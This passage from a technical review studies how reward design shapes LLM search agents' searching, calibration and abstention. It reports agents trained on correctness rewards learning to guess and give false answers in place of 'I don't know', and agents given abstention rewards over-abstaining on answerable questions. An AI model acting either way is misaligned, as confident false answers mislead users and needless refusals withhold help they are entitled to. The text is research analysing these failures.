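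Designers could also use the classification from SAAS to withhold coverage credit on questions the model can answer without searching. Tang and colleagues did not try this, as their reward has no coverage term. Withholding credit would remove the incentive to search on those questions, but it would not help with the fragrance question. The model can't answer the whole question from memory, so it would still earn credit for both documents, including the one that names the singer.

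## Confidence, abstention and false answers

Most of the rewards described so far give 0 to a wrong answer and would also give 0 to "I don't know". A user can look elsewhere after an "I don't know" but may believe a false answer. To decide when to abstain, or decline to answer, an agent needs some idea of how likely it is to be right. Papers on search agents use "confidence" to mean three different things.

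### Three kinds of confidence

| Confidence that | In the fragrance example | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| a search is needed | Does the model already know where Britney Spears was born? | Its success rate without search, or its own estimate of that rate |
| the query has the right wording | Does it strongly prefer one phrasing of the birthplace query? | The probability of each token in the query |
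| the final answer is right | Having read the passages, how likely is McComb to be correct? | Its stated confidence, compared with its accuracy |

A model may be certain that it needs to look up a person's birthplace, uncertain which of several equally good queries to use, and certain of the answer after reading the passage.

Confidence is calibrated if it matches accuracy, so that 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. Expected calibration error measures the mismatch. It sorts $N$ answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap in each bin, weighted by the number of answers $n_b$ in it:

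$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

An agent that claims 90% confidence in every answer and gets 60% right has an error of 0.3.

*Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) asked a model how likely it was to answer PopQA questions correctly without retrieval. The calibration error was 0.618, and a correction curve fitted on separate questions cut it to 0.029. The paper doubts that reinforcement learning would teach a model to estimate its chances accurately without such a correction, because long training on a question set is more likely to make it memorize facts. However, a low calibration error doesn't show that a model can tell which questions it knows. A model that answers 20% of a set correctly would have an error of zero if it reported 20% confidence on every question.

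Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, tested whether a model can distinguish questions it can answer from memory from those it cannot. Their method, CARL, trains an extra output of the model to predict whether a rollout will succeed. When they compared predictions made before any search, the questions the model could answer from memory received the higher prediction 93% of the time for the 7B model and 85% for the 3B model.

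*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports that training search agents with rewards for calibration made their confidence in final answers better calibrated, while their accuracy stayed competitive with that of agents rewarded only for correct answers. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (2025) measures an agent's behavior instead of its stated confidence. It counts an agent as overconfident if it answers on poor evidence and overcautious if it holds back when the evidence is good.

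### Rewarding confident queries

In *Search Wisely*, Wu and colleagues found that rollouts with more confident queries were more often correct. They sampled five rollouts per question from four 3B Search-R1 agents and measured each rollout's confidence as the probability of the least likely token in its queries. The most confident rollouts were more accurate than the least confident ones in ten of 16 comparisons (four agents on four test sets) and equally accurate in the other six.

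Their method, β-GRPO, turns this into a reward:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer is correct and } \min_t P(\text{query token } t) > \beta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The threshold $\beta$ is 0.4. If the tokens of a query have probabilities of 0.9, 0.95, 0.35 and 0.99, the rollout earns nothing because 0.35 is below the threshold, even if its answer is right. A rollout that never searches has no query to test, so it needs only a correct answer to earn the reward.

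Training from scratch with this reward did not produce useful search behavior, so Wu and colleagues started from a trained 3B Search-R1 agent and continued training it with either the ordinary outcome reward or the new one.

| | Outcome reward | β-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, seven test sets | 30.9% | 34.4% |
| Over-search rate | 21.10% | 19.89% |
| Under-search rate | 42.04% | 34.71% |

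The under-search rate, which counts errors in steps without a search, fell by 7.3 points, while the over-search rate fell by only 1.2 points. Average accuracy changed little with the threshold, from 34.1% at 0.2 to 33.6% at 0.6.

The method mainly measures confidence in the wording of a query, although Wu and colleagues describe it as sharpening the model's sense of its knowledge boundary. The calculation includes the markers around the query, and the probability of the opening marker reflects the decision to search. But the least likely token sets the score, and that token will often be a word with several good alternatives. For example, a model may assign a high probability to searching for a birthplace but split the probability of the next word in the query between "born" and "birthplace".

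The reward may also favor copying the user's question into the search query. In the paper's example, the trained agent did this word for word and found the answer. Copied words are easy to predict, so such a query passes the threshold. Copying works for a question about one fact, but in the fragrance example the second query has to name Britney Spears, whom the question doesn't mention.

### What searching does to abstention

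Searching can make a model less likely to abstain on questions with no good answer. In an Apple study of over-searching, Xie and colleagues built OverSearchQA, a test set of 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. They matched answerable and unanswerable questions for length and subject so that a model couldn't separate them by style. Nine models answered the questions with and without a search tool. Another model judged the results and counted a request for clarification as abstention. The table shows how often the models correctly abstained.

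| Why the question is unanswerable | Example | No search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows | Who won the 2030 World Cup? | 65.0% | 60.4% |
| False premise | How many eggs do tigers lay? | 69.6% | 60.7% |
| Missing context | What is the capital of Georgia? | 27.7% | 22.0% |
| Average | | 54.7% | 47.7% |

On answerable questions, search raised average accuracy from 55.5% to 68.8%. The paper's text reports a 24.0% gain in accuracy and a 12.8% loss in abstention, which are relative changes equal to 13.3 and 7.0 percentage points.

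Most of the fall in abstention came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which abstained correctly on 60.8% of unanswerable questions without search and 27.5% with it. The average for the other eight models fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%, and Kimi-K2's rate rose slightly. The gain in accuracy, by contrast, was large for every model.

The overall accuracy of o4-mini at different search limits, given earlier, combines two opposite trends. Accuracy on answerable questions jumped with the first turn, peaked at around seven turns and then leveled off, while abstention on unanswerable questions kept falling. These changes nearly cancel, so overall accuracy barely moved after the first turn.

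Xie and colleagues report a similar trade-off for reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long o4-mini thinks.

| Reasoning effort | Answer accuracy | Correct abstention | Tokens Per Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 74.1% | 46.6% | 517 |
| Medium | 74.3% | 46.2% | 1,003 |
| High | 74.6% | 45.4% | 1,492 |

With 594 questions of each kind, accuracy rose by three questions from low to high, and abstention fell by seven. Neither change is clear evidence of a trend, but the near tripling of the cost is.

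### Negative evidence and attempts to restore abstention

Search results also affect whether models abstain. Xie and colleagues sorted retrieved documents into positive ones, which seem to support an answer, and negative ones, which indicate that the question can't be answered. On unanswerable questions, the models abstained 16% to 20% of the time when they retrieved only positive documents and 89% to 99% of the time when they retrieved only negative ones. Negative documents made up only 13% to 22% of what the models retrieved for these questions, because people write far more about known facts than about what remains unknown.

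This comparison does not show how much of the difference the documents caused, because a question that returns only negative documents may be a famous unsolved problem that a model would recognize anyway. Adding negative documents to the collection is a better test, and it had a small effect. The table shows this effect and the effects of three prompt changes, averaged over six models.

| Change | Answer accuracy | Correct abstention | Tokens Per Correctness |
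|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 50.2% | 733 |
| Tell the model that it may abstain | 69.9% | 60.2% | 555 |
| Show examples of abstention | 69.6% | 63.4% | 584 |
| Have the model first judge whether the question is answerable | 69.9% | 61.5% | 664 |
| Add ten negative documents per question | 70.9% | 53.8% | 736 |

Xie and colleagues suggest that the added documents ranked too low in the search results or that the many positive documents outweighed them.

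The prompts worked better, but the models still answered more than a third of the unanswerable questions. Showing examples gained 13.2 points on unanswerable questions and lost 1.8 on answerable ones, so it raises the total number of correct responses only if more than about 12% of questions are unanswerable. Half of the questions in OverSearchQA are unanswerable, but they come from existing test sets, not search logs, so they don't show what share to expect in use. If a false answer does more harm than a missing one, showing examples is worthwhile at a lower share.

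### The same test on newer models

The models in the Apple study date from 2024 and 2025. *HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer ones, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, on 889 unanswerable questions that take two to five steps. The flaw that makes a question unanswerable comes at the start, in the middle or at the end of the chain of steps. Each model could make up to eight searches of a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. A refusal counted as correct only if the model gave the right reason. The table shows five of the ten models.

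| Model | Correct refusal, no search | Correct refusal, with search | False answer, no search | False answer, with search | Used up its searches without answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 41.4% | 42.9% | 52.9% | 50.6% | 4.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.6% | 26.8% | 47.4% | 46.7% | 23.3% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 36.8% | 24.0% | 58.7% | 39.9% | 33.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.5% | 25.2% | 68.8% | 72.7% | 0.1% |
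| GLM-5.1 | 24.5% | 13.8% | 74.6% | 35.5% | 50.4% |

Correct refusals fell with search for all of the ten models except Qwen3.5-397B. With search, GLM-5.1 gave less than half as many false answers because it ran out of searches on half of the questions and gave no answer, not because it became more honest.

HopRefusalBench also reports that search overturned 20.4% to 67.3% of the correct refusals that models gave without it, and turned only 4.2% to 16.9% of the other cases into correct refusals. These rates exaggerate the effect of search. A model that refused a random 30% of questions in each run would seem to lose 70% of its correct refusals and gain correct refusals in 30% of the other cases, even if search had no effect. The net change in correct refusals is the fairer measure, and for GPT-5.4 it was a fall of 3.3 points.

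Every model did best when the flaw came at the end of the chain. Qwen3.5-397B correctly refused 55.4% of those questions, compared with 29.6% when the flaw came at the start and 31.2% in the middle. When the flaw comes early, the rest of the question gives the model something plausible to keep searching for.

Stopping searching sooner did not make a model more honest. GPT-5.4 kept searching in only 11.6% of the rollouts where it had already found or stated sufficient grounds for refusing, the lowest share of the ten models, but it also gave the most false answers. The researchers turned off extended reasoning and didn't tell the models that they could refuse, so these figures describe the models' default behavior rather than their best.

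### Training on correct answers makes "I don't know" rare

*BAPO* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) measured how an outcome reward affects abstention by comparing a 7B Qwen2.5 model with ReSearch, an agent that other researchers had trained from that model with a reward for correct answers. The prompt told both to say "I don't know" if they couldn't solve the question. The rate of "I don't know" was 18.75% for the original model and 3.65% for ReSearch.

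The test had only 80 questions, 20 from each of the four multi-step sets. The published percentages imply these counts:

| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33 | 32 | 15 |
| After training | 41 | 36 | 3 |

The trained agent answered "I don't know" three times, down from 15, and gave eight more right answers and four more wrong ones. The four extra wrong answers could be chance, but the drop in abstentions probably isn't.

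A reward that gives 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know" favors guessing, because a guess with any chance $p$ of being right earns $p$ on average. Suppose eight rollouts all fail to find the evidence. Four say "I don't know" and four guess, and one of the guesses is right. Under GRPO, the lucky guess gets an advantage of +2.65. The three wrong guesses and the four abstentions all get −0.38, so training discourages honest abstentions as much as wrong answers. *To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trained 7B agents with this reward, and they abstained on only 1% to 2% of questions.

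Some designers subtract points for wrong answers instead of rewarding abstention, but the two are equivalent. If a correct answer earns 1, abstaining 0 and a wrong answer $-w$, guessing has the higher expected reward when the probability of being correct, $p$, exceeds $w/(1+w)$. If abstaining instead earns $a$ and a wrong answer 0, the threshold is $a$. Setting $w = 1$ gives the same threshold as $a = 0.5$, and after normalization GRPO produces identical advantages for these two schemes.

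### How a flat reward for abstaining goes wrong

Liu and colleagues first tried rewarding abstention directly in a 3B model, giving each "I don't know" an extra 0.5 in any group of rollouts without a correct answer. The model learned to say "I don't know" instead of attempting hard problems, and its accuracy improved less than under the ordinary reward.

This reward reinforces abstention, because the more the model abstains, the more often a group has no correct answer and abstaining earns the highest reward. With eight rollouts and a 10% chance of success per attempt, a group has no correct answer 43% of the time. That rises to 66% if the model abstains in half of its rollouts, and to 92% if it abstains in 90% of them.

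Keeping the abstention reward small does little to prevent excessive abstention. Zhang and colleagues gave a reward of 0.05 for each abstention when they trained an agent from scratch, and the agent ended up abstaining on 99.9% of questions. In principle, an agent should still answer when it has more than a 5% chance of being right. But in a group where every answer is wrong, dividing by the standard deviation turns the 0.05 reward into a full-size advantage, just as it magnifies a small search penalty.

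BAPO (Boundary-Aware Policy Optimization) keeps the 0.5 reward for groups without a correct answer and controls when it applies.

1. In an exploration stage, the reward is off unless fewer than 5% of responses are "I don't know". The agent learns to search and answer first.
2. When the score on held-out questions has stopped improving for five steps, a plateau stage begins and the reward is on. The agent also retries questions on which every rollout failed, up to two more times, until one rollout succeeds or abstains.
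3. In the plateau stage, the reward stays off for any question on which the eight rollouts gave at least four different answers, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that the model is still exploring.

The last rule is debatable because an agent that gives many different answers across eight rollouts may also be guessing, which is when abstaining would be most useful. Removing the rule only slightly worsened the results for a 3B model. Precision is the share of answered questions that the agent got right.

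| Version | Accuracy | Precision | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward only | 45.1% | 45.1% | 0% |
| BAPO | 44.8% | 52.8% | 16.8% |
| Without the rule on different answers | 43.3% | 52.0% | 20.4% |
| Without that rule or the two stages | 37.8% | 56.0% | 35.2% |
| 0.5 for every "I don't know" | 30.6% | 62.4% | 53.1% |

Liu and colleagues summarize the 7B results as a relative gain of 11.8% in precision and a relative loss of 2.2% in accuracy. Averaged over the four test sets, precision rose from 51.7% to 57.8% and accuracy fell from 51.7% to 50.5%. Their figures imply that wrong answers fell from about 48 to 36 per hundred questions, so the agent avoided about 11 false answers for each correct answer it lost.

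Some of BAPO's abstentions were unnecessary. The agent trained only on correctness made five attempts at each question that BAPO declined. It failed every time on 76.7% of these questions and answered the other 23.3% correctly at least once.

### Paying more for abstaining on harder questions

Zhang and colleagues vary the reward for abstaining by question in their method, AWA-RL (Abstention-Aware Reinforcement Learning). They first estimate an agent's success rate $p$ on each training question, then pay for abstaining

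$$r = 1 - p^{\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is a constant between 0 and 1 that they call the courage factor. With $\gamma = 0.2$, abstaining earns 0.45 on a question that the agent gets right 5% of the time and 0.13 on one that it gets right half the time. A further adjustment lowers the reward if the agent abstains more than expected in a batch and raises it if the agent abstains less.

Zhang and colleagues explain the formula by comparing $p^\gamma$ with $1 - p^\gamma$, which would put the break-even success rate at about 3%. But an agent that answers earns $p$ on average, not $p^\gamma$, so answering earns more than abstaining under the formula only when the success rate is above about 25%.

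Training began with 5,000 example rollouts from a stronger model. The table gives average results on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue.

| Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.2 on every question | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% |

The flat reward and AWA-RL removed almost the same number of wrong answers, but the flat reward lowered accuracy by 6.4 points and AWA-RL by only 2.3. The results also depended heavily on the starting point. With a flat reward of 0.2, the agent collapsed completely without the example rollouts but was usable with them.

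### Four combinations of memory and retrieval

A model may be unable to answer a question because it doesn't know the answer, because the search returns nothing useful, or both. BAPO and AWA-RL treat these failures as one condition, while Feng, Jiang and Wu (2026) separate them in *KbSD*, following their earlier work.

| | Retrieved evidence is good | Retrieved evidence is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Memory is reliable | Combine the two | Answer from memory |
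| Memory is unreliable | Rely on the evidence | Abstain |

The model's memory counts as reliable if at least 60% of its search-free answers to the question are correct, and evidence counts as good if its quality score is at least 0.5. During training, a copy of the model receives a hint containing the right answer and whether memory is reliable and evidence is good, then writes a rollout. The model learns to produce similar rollouts without the hint. The reward also penalizes abstaining when memory is reliable, evidence is good, or both.

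A per-call penalty helps when the agent's memory is reliable and does harm when its memory is unreliable and good evidence is available. When both memory and evidence are poor, searching less saves money, but whether the agent then abstains or makes something up depends on the rest of the reward.

Feng and colleagues report an unreliability rate of 41.18% for their 7B agent, compared with 57.99% for their earlier method and 69.32% for Search-R1. The measure is 100% minus the sum of the agent's F1 score and its abstention rate, so it treats every abstention as a good outcome, and an agent that never answered would score a perfect 0%. The improvement therefore combines better answers with more abstentions. Feng and colleagues also report that abstention rates were low on easier sets such as 2WikiMultiHopQA and much higher on harder ones such as MuSiQue, as a well-calibrated agent's would be.

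KbSD did not teach the agent to search economically. In one example, the question named the navy that operated the submarine, but the agent searched ten times before answering. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that this was excessive.

### What a search penalty does to false answers

There is very little direct evidence on how search penalties affect confidence, abstention and false answers. No study seems to have trained a search agent with a per-call penalty and also reported its calibration or how often it abstained, though one may exist. BAPO, AWA-RL and KbSD change the reward for abstaining but do not penalize each search. Studies of search penalties mostly report accuracy and the number of calls. The effect of a penalty on false answers therefore has to be inferred from the two kinds of study together.

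A search penalty can remove false answers, because an agent that skips a search can't be misled by its results, but it can also add them, because the agent answers more questions from memory. Both may have happened with the 7B PPO agent that Wang and colleagues trained with their multiplicative penalty. Its accuracy on NQ barely changed, but which questions it got right did, although some of that would happen between any two training runs.

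If agents almost never abstain, almost every correct answer they lose is replaced by a false one. The accuracy losses reported earlier would then mean about five more false answers per hundred questions on NQ for the same study's 3B PPO agent, and about four more on HotpotQA for SAAS. SAAS lost no accuracy on TriviaQA, where memory is more reliable.

A model that is willing to abstain loses much less by skipping a search. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) tested commercial models on questions beyond their memory. The models, except GPT-5 mini, were instructed not to search needlessly. A Mistral model searched on only 20% of these questions. On the 152 where it didn't search, it answered 42 correctly and 20 wrongly, and abstained on the other 90, where an agent that had learned never to abstain would have had to guess. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast were better at deciding when to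 search, searching on 90% to 92% of the questions beyond their memory and only 1% of those within it.

Adding a search penalty to an outcome reward does not encourage abstention, and one version discourages it further. The table uses a penalty of 0.05 per call.

| Rollout | Outcome reward | Penalty on every rollout | Penalty on correct rollouts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses at once, wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
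| Guesses at once, right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Searches twice, answers wrongly | 0 | −0.10 | 0 |
| Searches twice, says "I don't know" | 0 | −0.10 | 0 |
| Searches twice, answers correctly | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

If the search penalty applies to every rollout, an agent that searches, finds no evidence and says so earns less reward than one that immediately makes up an answer. A correctness gate, which applies the penalty only when the answer is correct, removes that difference, but "I don't know" still earns no more than a false answer.

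When every answer in a group is wrong, the ungated penalty also makes GRPO reinforce the false answer that took the fewest searches, which may do lasting damage. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) reports that after training reinforced a model's own false answers, later versions of the model kept recalling them and became less likely to choose "None of the above" when it was offered. A penalty for drifting from the original model barely reduced the memorization. These models were not search agents, so the connection to search penalties is an inference.

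Rewarding abstention would address this, but it changes the price of searching. Suppose an agent has no useful guess, abstaining earns $a$, and one search has a chance $s$ of finding the answer. If the agent searches and then abstains when it finds nothing, an ungated penalty λ gives it $s + (1-s)a - \lambda$. Abstaining at once gives it $a$. Searching is better only if

$$s(1-a) > \lambda$$

With λ = 0.05 and no reward for abstaining, a search raises the expected reward only if its chance of success exceeds 5%. An abstention reward of $a = 0.5$ increases that threshold to 10%, and $a = 0.9$ increases it to 50%. Adding a generous abstention reward to a search penalty would teach the agent to give up early, even if each term works well by itself.

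A correctness gate avoids most of this. The search penalty then applies only if the agent finds the answer, so the agent's expected reward is $s(1-\lambda) + (1-s)a$. This is higher than the reward for abstaining immediately whenever $a < 1 - \lambda$, however small $s$ is. With λ = 0.05, searching first is therefore better for any abstention reward below 0.95. GRPO's normalization complicates both results, and nobody seems to have tested the combination.

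Even a gated penalty discourages checking, because a rollout that confirms a remembered fact with a search earns less than one that states it without searching. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026), which trained small models to use outside computation with a penalty for using it, warns that a very large penalty can similarly discourage correct rollouts that use a lot of it.

Penalties for opening pages carry a similar risk, because they would push an agent towards answering from search snippets alone. In *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), models' snippet-only answers were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.7% when the model opened a page without citing it and 1.3% when it also cited the page. The models chose when to open a page, so the questions may have differed too.

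CARL offers some evidence that an agent can learn to search less without a search penalty and without giving more false answers. It credits each part of a rollout by how much that part changed the predicted chance of success, so a search for something the model already knows gets almost no credit. At 7B, Kumar and colleagues found that CARL used the search tool on 38.6% of the questions it could answer from memory, compared with 82.6% for Search-R1, and answered more of them correctly (87.0% against 77.2%). On questions that needed a tool, it used one 97.8% of the time and made up fewer answers. Unlike Search-R1, CARL also rewrites search results into short notes, so the credit rule may not account for all of the gain.

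## Call caps, stated budgets and long research tasks

A per-call penalty acts during training, and the trained agent carries the resulting habits into every question it later answers. Developers can also limit an agent while it runs. A hard cap makes the software refuse any call after a fixed number. A stated budget is a number in the prompt, which the agent can track as it works. Developers can change either limit between requests without retraining the agent.

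Suppose there is a 50% chance that the web contains the page needed to answer a question. If it does, each search has a 20% chance of finding it. Each failed search then makes it less likely that the page exists.

| Failed searches so far | Chance that the page exists | Chance that the next search finds it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 34% | 6.8% |
| 5 | 25% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 10% | 1.9% |

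If a correct answer earns 1, each call subtracts 0.05 and the agent has no useful guess, it should stop after five failures. A cap of three would stop it while another search was still worth the penalty, and a cap of ten would allow five searches that were not. Training with a per-call penalty can in principle teach the agent when to stop, because the expected reward from another search depends on what that search is likely to find. But the penalty is then built into the model, and a user with a more important question can't lower it.

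A cap on search calls affects what the model learns only if it applies during training. A rollout that reaches the cap without an answer scores 0, so the model learns to answer sooner. With a stated budget, the agent knows the limit but not how many calls the question requires. It may ignore the limit, or use all the calls because they are available.

### Do agents use a larger budget?

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), a team mostly from Google, tested this in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*. They gave commercial models a search tool and a tool for reading web pages, with a separate cap on each. A run ended when the agent answered or reached either cap. The main test was BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that require persistent browsing. The table shows the results for Gemini-2.5-Pro when it had no information about its remaining budget.

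| Cap on each tool | Accuracy | Searches | Pages read | Runs that reached the search cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.3% | 7.87 | 0.60 | not reported |
| 30 | 10.5% | 13.77 | 1.33 | 9.2% |
| 50 | 12.4% | 13.95 | 1.31 | 0.8% |
| 100 | 12.6% | 14.24 | 1.36 | 0% |

With caps above 30, the agent barely used the extra allowance. It usually stopped on its own after concluding that it had the answer or was stuck. The 1.9-point gain in accuracy between caps of 30 and 50 may be mostly chance, since the agent made only 0.18 more searches per question and accuracy varied by about 1.2 points between repeated runs.

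The smaller Gemini-2.5-Flash reached the cap of 30 in 42.8% of runs. Raising the cap to 50 added six searches per question but only 0.7 points of accuracy, so the extra searches rarely led to a correct answer.

Caps were far more harmful in software repair. Liu and colleagues ran Gemini-3-Flash-Preview on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with and without a Budget Tracker that shows the agent how many calls it has left.

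| Cap on calls | Solved, no tracker | Calls, no tracker | Solved, with tracker | Calls, with tracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36.8% | 46.0 | 55.4% | 45.7 |
| 60 | 53.2% | 50.7 | not reported | not reported |
| 70 | 63.0% | 53.6 | 70.0% | 55.1 |

Without the tracker, raising the cap from 50 to 70 calls let the agent solve another 26.2% of the tasks, although the average run grew by only 7.6 calls. Many runs must have been close to a solution when they hit the cap. With the cap at 50, adding the tracker let the agent solve another 18.6% of the tasks with no extra calls, presumably because it knew when it had to finish.

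The tracker needs no training. After every tool result, it adds a line with the calls used and the calls remaining. The prompt also advises the agent how to use its remaining calls. With at least 70% of the budget left, for example, the agent should send three to five queries at once and read up to three pages. With 10% to 30% left, it should send one focused query.

On BrowseComp, Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 12.8% with the tracker and a cap of 10, about the same as without the tracker at a cap of 100. It made 40% fewer searches than the untracked agent and cost 6.8 cents per question instead of 9.9. Compared with the untracked agent at a cap of 10, though, it searched slightly more, read almost twice as many pages and cost 1.6 cents more. At a cap of 100, the tracker raised accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 points across three models and three question sets. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of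 knowing the budget from the effect of the advice on how to use it.

There is little evidence that agents use up a budget just because they have it. On 114 simulated customer-service tasks, raising the cap from 30 to 50 changed nothing for the agent without a tracker, which averaged 6.59 calls either way. With the tracker, the same change raised the average from 6.66 to 6.82 calls and the success rate from 61.4% to 63.2%. The larger cap seems to have influenced an agent that was rarely near its limit, though the difference is small. The effect could be stronger on easy questions, because the tracker bases its advice on the share of the budget left, not the question's difficulty. An agent with 100 searches would begin a simple lookup with three to five queries. Liu and colleagues used questions that require searching, so their results don't show how often this happens.

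Their larger system, BATS, plans, checks each proposed answer, and starts another attempt with whatever budget remains. When it reaches one of the caps, another model picks the best answer. With caps of 100, BATS scored 24.6% on BrowseComp with Gemini-2.5-Pro, using 87.3 searches and 13.6 page visits per question. The cost per question rose from about 10 cents to $1.10, or roughly $8 for each additional correct answer. BATS scored 18.7% when it stopped at the first answer that passed its own check, so the later attempts found many correct answers after the agent had accepted a wrong one.

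### Developers' instructions on effort

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that divides a question among subagents, which search in parallel. Early versions launched 50 subagents for simple queries, kept searching after they had enough results, and searched endlessly for sources that did not exist. Anthropic found that agents struggle to judge how much effort a task needs, so it wrote rules into the prompt. A simple fact calls for one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls. A direct comparison might need two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research might need more than ten subagents.

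These budgets vary with the type of question, so a simple lookup gets a smaller allowance than a research project. The lead agent still has to classify the question correctly. Anthropic reports that the rules help prevent agents from putting too much effort into simple queries, but gives no figures for their effect.

The same post explains why the company doesn't simply minimize calls. In its analysis of BrowseComp, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. This correlation doesn't show that a longer search would have made any particular failed run succeed, but it makes a low cap risky for hard questions.

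OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* includes a template for quick answers that sets "an absolute maximum of 2 tool calls" and tells the model to favor a fast answer even if it might not be fully correct. OpenAI calls the second instruction an escape hatch because it lets the model proceed while uncertain. This saves time but also permits the model to state something it hasn't confirmed. The template limits the harm by telling the model to report its findings and open questions if it needs longer, and to continue if the user agrees, so the user decides whether to search past the cap.

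The guide also describes a problem at Cursor, a company that makes a code editor. Cursor's prompt told the model to be thorough and get the full picture before replying. Older models needed this instruction, but on small tasks it often led GPT-5 to search repeatedly when its internal knowledge was enough. Softer wording fixed the problem. An instruction about effort can therefore become outdated when the model changes, and so can a penalty tuned on an older model.

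OpenAI's later *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* replaces the number with a stopping rule, which it calls a retrieval budget. For ordinary questions, the model should run one broad search and answer if the results support the main request. It should search again only for reasons such as a missing fact, a request for exhaustive coverage, or an important claim that would otherwise lack support, and not to improve the phrasing or add examples. The guide also suggests telling the model to use the fewest useful rounds of tool calls, but not at the expense of correctness or required citations.

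This works like a correctness gate expressed in words. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* applies the same priorities to testing, saying that developers should count fewer calls as an improvement only if the answer still meets the required standard. The documentation for GPT-6 Astra warns of a different kind of early stopping, in which the model, being more likely to ask the user a question, may stop when the user expects it to make reasonable assumptions and continue.

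### A charge of 0.05 on a long task

Most search penalties come from experiments on questions that need one to four searches. A penalty of 0.05 per call takes at most 0.20 off the reward for those questions, but 20 calls cancel the whole reward of 1. The table applies the same penalty to Anthropic's rules as an illustration. The last row assumes each subagent makes as many calls as it would in a comparison task.

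| Type of question | Total calls | Total charge at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple fact | 3 to 10 | 0.15 to 0.50 |
| Direct comparison | 20 to 60 | 1.00 to 3.00 |
| Complex research | more than 100 | more than 5.00 |

Suppose each call carries a penalty of 0.05 and a correct answer earns 1. If a task takes 30 calls, success gives a reward of −0.5, so a model would do better to give up at once, for a reward of 0. Once it has made 20 of those calls, their penalties are the same whatever it does next. Ten more calls subtract 0.5 and the answer adds 1, so it should continue. But training on one reward per rollout lowers the probability of the whole successful attempt if the other attempts score higher.

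For example, suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and each search call is charged 0.05. If two of four GRPO rollouts find the answer after 40 calls and the other two guess wrongly after five, the correct rollouts earn −1 and the wrong ones −0.25. After normalization, the correct rollouts have an advantage of −1 and the wrong ones +1, so training teaches the model to guess. The correct rollouts get the positive advantage only if the charge is below 1/35, or about 0.029, per call.

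A correctness gate makes this worse because it removes the charge only from wrong rollouts, which then earn 0 while correct ones still earn −1. The gate protects needed searches on short questions, but once the charges can exceed the reward, a correct rollout can score lower than a wrong one.

AutoSearch's total reward for the $t_c$ searches that a question needs is $0.4 - 0.05\,t_c$, which is negative when $t_c$ is more than eight. The multiplicative factor that Wang and colleagues used for PPO never becomes negative, but with their setting of $c = 4$ it shrinks to 0.06 after 50 calls. They set $c$ equal to the call cap. If a longer task did the same with a cap of 100, the factor would be 0.71 after 50 calls and 0.5 at the cap.

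### Discounting by length

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, published one of the few accounts of a length incentive in training for long searches. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) describes an agent that averages 23 reasoning steps and explores more than 200 web addresses per task. In a correct rollout of $T$ steps, step $i$ receives the reward

$$r_i = r\,\gamma^{T-i}$$

where $r$ is the outcome reward and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The last step receives the full reward and earlier steps receive less. Of two correct rollouts, the shorter one gives its opening steps more credit. Wrong rollouts have no discount.

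The discount's exponent is the number of steps, not the number of search calls. Kimi-Researcher can run searches in parallel, so ten queries in one step lead to no more discounting than a single query. The discount encourages the agent to finish in fewer rounds, which saves time but not necessarily search fees.

With $n$ in $p(n)$ now counting steps instead of calls, another step is worthwhile if

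$$\gamma\,p(n+1) > p(n)$$

With $\gamma = 0.95$, a step is worth taking only if it raises the chance of success by about 5% of its current value, whether it is the second step or the fiftieth. $\gamma$ still has to suit the length of the task. The table compares what remains of a reward of 1 under five schemes. For the discounts, the number of steps is counted from the model's decision to the end of the task.

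| Calls or steps | Charge of 0.05 per call | Wang's factor, $c = 4$ | Wang's factor, $c = 100$ | Discount, $\gamma = 0.95$ | Discount, $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| 50 | −1.50 | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.08 | 0.61 |
| 100 | −4.00 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.37 |

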